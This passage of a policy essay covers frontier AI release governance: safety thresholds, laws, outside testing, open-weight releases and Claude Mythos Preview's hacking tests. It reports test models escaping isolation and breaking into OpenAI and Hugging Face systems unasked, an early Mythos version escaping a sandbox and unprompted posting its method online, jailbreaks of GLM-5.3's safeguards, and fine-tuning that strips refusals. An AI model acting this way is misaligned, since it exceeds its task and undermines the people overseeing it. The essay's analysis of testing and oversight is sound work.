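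Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes one trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Writing a better plan is far from making a weapon, and Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. But it had ruled this out for every earlier model and could not for Claude Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

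Anthropic added two kinds of safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers scanned requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related content. The company also tightened security around the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held them. Because weights are very large files, this limit would make them slow to copy and give staff a better chance of noticing a theft.

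Most users would rarely have triggered the classifiers, so the precaution barely inconvenienced them, though some biologists presumably had harmless questions blocked. Nobody knows whether it prevented an attack. But the policy worked in one respect, because Anthropic accepted extra costs without waiting for certainty.

The security half went less well. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access who set out to steal them. The company may have had good reasons, since such insiders are very hard to stop. But it met its standard for Claude Opus 4 only after narrowing it, and nobody outside the company had to approve the change.

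OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 over a model called Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out abilities at the Critical level. After more tests, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on 3 September, but planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first.

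Releasing a model to a small group first makes sense if the tests might have missed something. The essay *Staged release* argues that a company would have little need to do this if it measured dangerous abilities well, left a margin for error and caught misuse reliably. Its author doubted that any company did all of this very well.

### The promise to stop

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause developing and releasing models for as long as it couldn't provide the safeguards that the next level called for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, contrasts this with the version of 24 February 2026, which dropped the commitment.

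Anthropic's reason was that one company can't control the overall risk. If it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the companies that stopped would lose their ability to do safety research. So the policy now has two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally", but it promises to follow them where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

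The argument is serious, but Anthropic gave up a firm promise because of a dilemma that it expected to face and acknowledged had not yet arisen. OpenAI's framework has a comparable clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and keeps its own protections stronger than the rival's. Shevlane and Dafoe had asked researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. Both companies now have such a rule in writing, but they also allow themselves to depart from it.

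Anthropic (2026) replaced the old commitment with measures that it says will increase transparency and accountability. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself against them. It also publishes regular Risk Reports to explain why it believes a model's benefits justify its risks. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

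### When testing is itself the danger

The GPT-4 review took place between training and release. That timing relies on the assumption that a model can do little damage before outsiders get it, which proved false at OpenAI in 2026. Staff had turned down safeguards on some models to measure the full extent of their hacking abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

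Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices and said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise describes a review before the company's own employees start using a model. This is closer to the wider review that Koplin asked for.

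### What the law requires

According to GovAI, company frameworks like these served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The resulting laws mostly require developers to write such a framework and to report on how they applied it:

| | Before release | Can it stop a release? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A risk assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office | Signatories agree not to go ahead if they judge the risk unacceptable; under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict or recall a model | Duties under the Act since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
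| California's SB 53 | A public report on the model | No | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public report, much as in California | No | From January 2027 |

Companies sign the EU's voluntary code to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for the most capable models. A signatory has to assess the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and explain its decision to the AI Office. In most cases it must also have independent evaluators test the model. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn, but this power applies to models already on the market, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded.

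SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outsiders were involved. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model. The company also writes the framework itself, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

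New York came closest to giving the state power to block a release. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on the condition that it be amended to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. A fair objection to the ban is that courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" means for a technology with almost no record. Without it, though, a company can report a serious risk, release the model anyway and still comply with the law.

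### Federal testing in the United States

The US government's own tests remained voluntary as of early December 2026. On 4 August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had settled on a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. The White House didn't publish the framework. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures and lawmakers who attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

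The framework's text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents, but later declined to hand over the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check which abilities the government tests for or what result would worry it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen Executive Order 14409, objects to relying entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

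"Voluntary" also understates what the government can do. In June it temporarily restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models because the Department of Commerce feared users could bypass their safeguards. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told developers they must report security incidents. So the government had shown it could hold a model back, but it had not published any test that a model must pass.

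### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, tests leading models for dangerous abilities. It has no legal power to demand models, so it depends on companies to provide them. Anthropic did so before each release until 1 September 2026, when it launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences that only approved partners can use. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, citing the Financial Times, that only American organisations had vetted the model. Kelly (2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among US developers in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

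Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. The institute had tested OpenAI's Astra at about the same time, so there was no general ban on British testing then.

On 24 September, however, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The reported reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) includes a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies". By then Anthropic had declined to submit a second model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could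 withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

It is unclear whether Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute by choice or because of an earlier request from Washington. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

The American position is defensible, because a model that can find flaws in well-protected systems is valuable to any intelligence service, and testing American defences first takes only weeks. But two testing bodies are likely to find more problems than one would, and if the American review uses up the time before a release, British testers can add little. Outside testing that depends on permission from the company and its government can stop just when a model is most capable.

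### Reviewers whom the companies invite

Companies can also invite outside reviewers themselves, as OpenAI did with ARC. Anthropic aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. Anthropic's policy calls for at least one reviewer who is expert, candid and disinterested once a model crosses the threshold for automated research.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential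 information and ask for delays.

Anthropic redacts parts of the reports it publishes, for example to protect details of its training methods, so the public can't check everything in them. It can also change the terms of the review, and its August Risk Report lists such changes.

### Do developers still judge their own case?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own thresholds, run many of the tests and decide what the results mean. They can also change the rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its August Risk Report lists changes to its thresholds for automated research and for new weapons. OpenAI was rewriting its framework the month that Astra approached the highest threshold.

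Some of these changes were probably improvements, because the first thresholds were guesses about models that nobody had built. But people outside the companies can't easily tell whether a change made a rule better or only more convenient for the company. Koplin left open whether an independent board should have binding powers, and the companies' frameworks don't create such a board.

METR's review of the August Risk Report shows some of what an outside reviewer can add. Anthropic had argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions. It also had Claude review the argument, but that review was hardly independent. In October METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and it gave less credit to the safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".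 METR also saw examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than someone reading only the published report could tell.

Even if the objection is right, companies sometimes choose the stricter course. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when the evidence was unclear. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The announcement came nine months after Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy. But the pause is voluntary, so it doesn't bind competitors, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

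Both companies say they want more outside control. OpenAI supports stronger public institutions to test models before release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Until a law requires it, developers can decide for themselves whether to do so.

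Self-interest would remain if officials made the decision, as the White House's request to keep models from British testers suggests. Officials would at least need to publish the standard they apply, so that others could check their judgement too. By December 2026, the EU had published its criteria but could intervene only once a model was on the market, while the US had held models back under secret criteria.

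## LLaMA and gpt-oss: releases that cannot be taken back

A review before release matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. Two US senators thought Meta had done almost no review before it gave researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, but first it trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as it could make it.

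### The LLaMA leak

Meta let researchers apply for access to LLaMA, and CyberScoop reported that it approved them case by case. Approved researchers could download the whole model, including its weights. Meta said it wanted their help with faults such as bias and false statements. At the time, Google and OpenAI were keeping their best models on their own servers.

Within days someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Copies spread through BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no central site could delete it. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to the page where it shared its own code. Matthew Di Ferrante, an AI researcher, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

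Meta's approval process controlled only who got the first copies. A leak becomes more likely as a developer approves more people. Suppose each approved researcher has a 1% chance of leaking the files, through malice or a careless backup. With four recipients, the number of research partners OpenAI had for GPT-2, the chance of at least one leak is about 4%. With 30, roughly the number of teams that got the largest Grover, it is 26%. With 500, it is over 99%. The 1% is invented, but any similar figure makes a leak close to certain once a programme is large enough to be useful to a whole field. A strict contract might lower the odds, but it can't undo a leak.

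On 6 June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they called the leak of LLaMA regrettable but predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead. They also complained that Meta had written little about possible abuse in its paper on the model, whereas OpenAI had documented its testing of GPT-4 at length.

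The senators' main evidence of danger was that LLaMA wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. They feared spam, fraud and malware, but three months after the leak they could point only to mild misuse, such as automated profiles and conversations on the dating app Tinder. That is only weak reassurance, since nobody could monitor what people did with their copies.

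After vetting failed, Meta gave it up rather than tightening it. It published Llama 2 for general use in July 2023, followed by Llama 3 and 3.1 in 2024 (timeline in Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). Meta at first kept the weights of its next family of models, Muse Spark, private, but it published Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026.

This time Meta did review the model. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it reported extra safety training and said that the model met the thresholds in its own risk framework. But it released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". The model has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which needed some $200,000 worth of chips to run. Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, partly because it uses only 42 billion parameters for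 each token. The cost of equipment is therefore a much weaker barrier to misuse than it was two years earlier.

### Training gpt-oss to do harm

The gpt-oss model was the first language model whose weights OpenAI had published since GPT-2. It came in two sizes, and the tests focused on the larger one, which has about 120 billion parameters.

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests the wrong model, because an attacker can fine-tune the refusals away. The team, which worked at OpenAI, therefore fine-tuned the model as an attacker would and measured the result, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

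They imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars for computing, who could not train a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and ran it on OpenAI's own training software, which was probably better than what most attackers would have.

OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost none of them and did as well as before on general tests. OpenAI next trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles like those security students solve in competitions, and it released neither version.

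The team compared the results with o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and in biology also with the best open-weight models of the time, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba:

| | Biology | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web | Slight, and within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | Worse on three of OpenAI's four tests; about equal on average in tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | Equal or worse on every test |
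| Compared with other open-weight models | Usually the best, by a small margin | Not compared |

Even after the extra training, gpt-oss did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, it mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

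OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the maliciously trained gpt-oss stayed below High. Wallace and colleagues thought that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models, but not significantly. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

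This test is much better than counting refusals, and it came before the release, when it could still change the decision. It has gaps, though, several of which the team acknowledges. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They didn't train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data, which an attacker might do. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models in the same way. That last gap makes gpt-oss look riskier relative to its rivals than it was, so it supports the decision to publish.

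The study also covered only dangers on the framework's list, which no longer included persuasion, so it left out propaganda.

### Marginal risk, step by step

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models to estimate its marginal risk, or what it would add to existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure. The short summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) gives its six steps, which apply to the two releases as follows:

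| Step | LLaMA | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say who would do what harm | The senators listed spam, fraud, malware and harassment | Skilled attackers with large budgets; novices seeking help with known biological threats |
| 2. Estimate the risk without the release | People could write such messages by hand or use GPT-J, and some could trick ChatGPT | Measured with tests of o3 and, for biology, three other open-weight models |
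| 3. Look at existing defences | Not examined in the letter | Hardly examined |
| 4. Give evidence of the added risk | One refused request, and some dating profiles | Test scores after malicious fine-tuning |
| 5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | The senators noted that nobody could update or control the copies | A general call for society to become more resilient |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Few stated by either side | A long list of limitations |

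Any swindler can write a begging letter, so the marginal risk of LLaMA writing one more is close to zero. The marginal risk could be considerable if it wrote a hundred thousand different letters, each tailored to its victim, because few swindlers have time to do that. The senators' example doesn't distinguish between these cases. Answering the first question carefully (who would do what, and on what scale?) would have either strengthened their complaint or shown that it was weak.

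OpenAI's study compares the models well but includes little about defences. A hospital can't learn from a test score whether its network would survive an attack by someone using gpt-oss. Kapoor and colleagues found similar gaps throughout the field. They concluded that earlier research could not establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that people who disagreed had often examined different steps in assessing that risk.

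The answer also depends on what counts as an existing tool. OpenAI used o3 without its refusals to represent what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model. That is a reasonable comparison for a patient attacker, but the best open-weight model is a fairer one for someone OpenAI has banned, and a release adds more when measured against that model.

### Small steps

As with the stages of GPT-2, each new open-weight model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose danger begins at 100 points on some scale, the best open model scores 60, and every developer promises to publish nothing more than five points better than what is already out. The eighth release can reach 100 without anyone breaking the promise.

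Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and propose considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss by first asking whether the model could reach High at all, and then whether it was better than its rivals. In the invented example, an absolute limit of 90 would stop the seventh release, however small the increase.

Someone who prefers to rely on marginal risk can reply that defenders improve between releases, though how much this helps depends on how fast the releases come and how fast defenders repair their systems. They can also reply that withholding the seventh model leaves the sixth in circulation, so the public would lose the seventh's benefits for very little extra safety. That is right for a single developer, but if every developer reasons this way, the danger arrives anyway. An absolute limit avoids this only if all the leading developers keep to it, because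 once one crosses it, the others can truthfully say that their own releases add little.

That had largely happened in hacking a year after gpt-oss. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which can build complete software attacks without human help. Z.ai's tests differed from OpenAI's, but GLM-5.3 is clearly far more capable at hacking than gpt-oss or o3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of this ability and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

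Z.ai had added safeguards, including a system to screen requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past these safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and gains if people distrust open ones. But anyone with the weights can check the result, which is not true of most companies' claims about their own models.

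A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, to argue that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections and that better reasoning can make its misuse more practical. It proposes predefined triggers for retesting. Defenders could learn of a danger from a later test, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

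Outside enforcement is weak as well. The White House's voluntary testing framework did not cover open-source models in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If so, the framework left out the models for which testing before release matters most.

### The case for open weights

The senators who criticised Meta also conceded that access to the full model permits research and testing that closed systems such as GPT-4 make difficult. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) agrees in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own, need the weights. EleutherAI had said the same when it published its models.

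Competition lowers prices for attackers as well as for other users. AISI ran a long simulated cyberattack with several models and estimated the cost at the developers' own rates. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. In August 2026 DeepSeek became the most requested developer on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, so it is not neutral, but it also reports that businesses put open models into everyday use less often than closed ones, mainly because open models are harder to set up and maintain.

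Open weights also protect privacy. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building. The developer can't change or retire the model, which matters to anyone who has spent months testing a particular version. Some models work without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phone.

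Kapoor and colleagues count a wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open models, along with innovation and transparency. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand, for example, has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language too small to interest a large company, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. No American company can take those models away. The wider distribution of power has limits, because most users of an open model still depend on whoever can afford to train the next one. According to Mozilla's figures, seven of the ten models most used through OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight models built in China, so OpenRouter's users had escaped dependence on a few American companies partly by relying on a few Chinese ones.

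Defenders can use open models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test models broke into its systems in 2026. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital, for example, can't change its methods in a week the way a criminal gang can.

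Both describe real cases, and the disagreement resembles the one over Grover. Hugging Face has expert staff who can put a model to work within hours, but most organisations don't, and they depend on software companies to send them fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox that were already public, but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Giving defenders the same model would not have helped those users unless somebody also delivered the fixes sooner.

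These benefits don't require every model to be open. An open model somewhat weaker than the best would serve the farmer, the hospital and most researchers. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for models that stay well below a dangerous threshold, as gpt-oss did, and weakest for the first open model to cross one.

### How far behind are open models?

The most recent measurement is from 3 December 2026, when the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that combines several tests. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

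The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags, especially for hacking:

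| Measured by | Ability | When | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can finish | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general lag has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, by Raschka's measure, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. In hacking, AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Its estimate and Epoch's later one come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

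An index also averages abilities that matter to different people. Mozilla found open models level with closed ones at building web pages but clearly behind in expert office work. The relevant gap for a release decision is the one in the dangerous ability, and for hacking that gap is closer to six months than three.

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The gap between the best closed and open models is therefore probably larger than any of the figures, although a private model helps defenders only if its developer lets them use it.

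### What the gap does to a restriction

By the head-start rule, a restriction stops mattering once someone else releases an equal model. If open-weight models follow four to seven months behind, withholding a model for two months gives defenders two months, and withholding it permanently gives them only four to seven. Making a long restriction permanent therefore adds little protection and mainly harms honest users, who go without the model while attackers download one just as good.

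The lag is a past average, and rivals might take longer to match a restricted model because they can't study its answers. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability made in April by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that comparable models "have now arrived". They meant GLM-5.3, whose weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

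The Epoch study, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a less dramatic account. It places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Both accounts can be right if an attacker doesn't need the best model. The head start then ends when an open model is good enough for the attack in question, which may be well before it matches the restricted one.

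People can use such a model without owning a powerful computer, because hosting companies will run it for them. Seven offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta published it. A host can watch for abuse, as OpenAI does, but customers it bans can go to another host, or rent a server and run the model themselves.

Z.ai defended its release of GLM-5.3 by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced cyber defence tools, not just a few closed companies. The reporters Baptista and Chen note that Z.ai presented the model as a challenge to Mythos. The argument is weak while no open model can do the same damage, because releasing one then gives attackers a capability they lacked. It becomes much stronger once such a model is public, since attackers no longer need the restricted model and small teams still lack access to it. A company that restricts a model therefore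 has a few months to get it, or the repairs it makes possible, to the people who will be attacked first.

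## Claude Mythos Preview: a model first given to defenders of software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not intend to release to the public. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a computer, steal from it or take it over. This skill came from general improvements in writing code, not from specific training, and the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic therefore gave it first to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they would have what it called a head start over attackers.

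Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners for the programme, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also promised $4 million in donations to groups working on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

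Partners used the model through an API and could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but didn't block any, because defenders sometimes need to write exploits too, for example to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its choice of partners to prevent misuse.

### A decision outside Anthropic's own policy

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, the company had assessed the risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, from models acting against their developers' intentions, and from AI speeding up AI research. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. The assessment did not cover hacking, although OpenAI's equivalent framework had a threshold for it.

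Anthropic's staff deserve some credit for acting on a danger that their thresholds did not cover. But the restriction was voluntary, so no rule determined when it should end. Anthropic wrote that it needed to make progress on safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely, but did not say how good the safeguards would have to be.

The restriction also began after Anthropic's own staff had started using an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

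### What the tests showed

The most quoted figures come from a test on the Firefox browser, reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The team at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview flaws that its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox. Mythos Preview turned them into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

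The formal version of the test had 250 trials, so 181 successes would be a rate of about 72%. That is a large increase from almost nothing, but the conditions were easier than in a real attack. The model attacked only one part of Firefox, without the outer layers that normally contain the damage, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in a newer version. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. When the team removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could use four different flaws in total, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

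The test therefore measured how reliably the model could use a weakness once it had one. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. That result may matter more than the test for judging misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe had worried about this sort of help, which reaches people who couldn't have written the code themselves. It is an anecdote, though, and Carlini and colleagues don't report how often such attempts failed.

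The searches were also cheap. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let a stranger crash a machine over the internet. All thousand runs together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run alone cost under $50, but the total is the fairer figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

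Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

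These simulated networks had no security staff and no defensive software. The model also wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, whereas a real intruder who does so may have only minutes left. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It found the model about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so the trend would have predicted a model this good in about November 2026. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits flaws it already knows about. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in finding new flaws.

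### How near was GPT-5.5?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and some people soon argued that it was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. If so, either Anthropic had exaggerated or the benefit of its restriction had lasted less than a month.

Part of the confusion was about versions. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 was very close to that one. Project Glasswing's partners had a stronger version, which AISI tested later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for the simulated attacks, and Epoch AI provides the comparison with the trend:

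| Model | Company network | Industrial equipment | Months ahead of trend (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | None | |
| Mythos Preview, as partners had it | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 (3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None | 3 (1 to 5) |

Several of the older tests also caused confusion because they had become so easy that both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Mythos Preview clearly led on newer, harder tests of exploit-writing.

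Ten attempts is a small sample. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, chance alone would give the first at least six of those successes almost one time in five. The intervals in the last column also overlap. But the different tests mostly point the same way, and the most reasonable reading is that GPT-5.5 was a few months behind the model the partners had and roughly level with the one Anthropic had a little earlier.

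People who considered Mythos overhyped took GPT-5.5's scores as support, since that model's release had caused no visible disaster. Wiblin replies in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that two companies with such a model would be more worrying than one, because the ability would be spreading faster. This is a good answer about the danger, but it doesn't support Anthropic's restriction, which can't protect anyone from OpenAI's customers.

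### Did defenders find more flaws?

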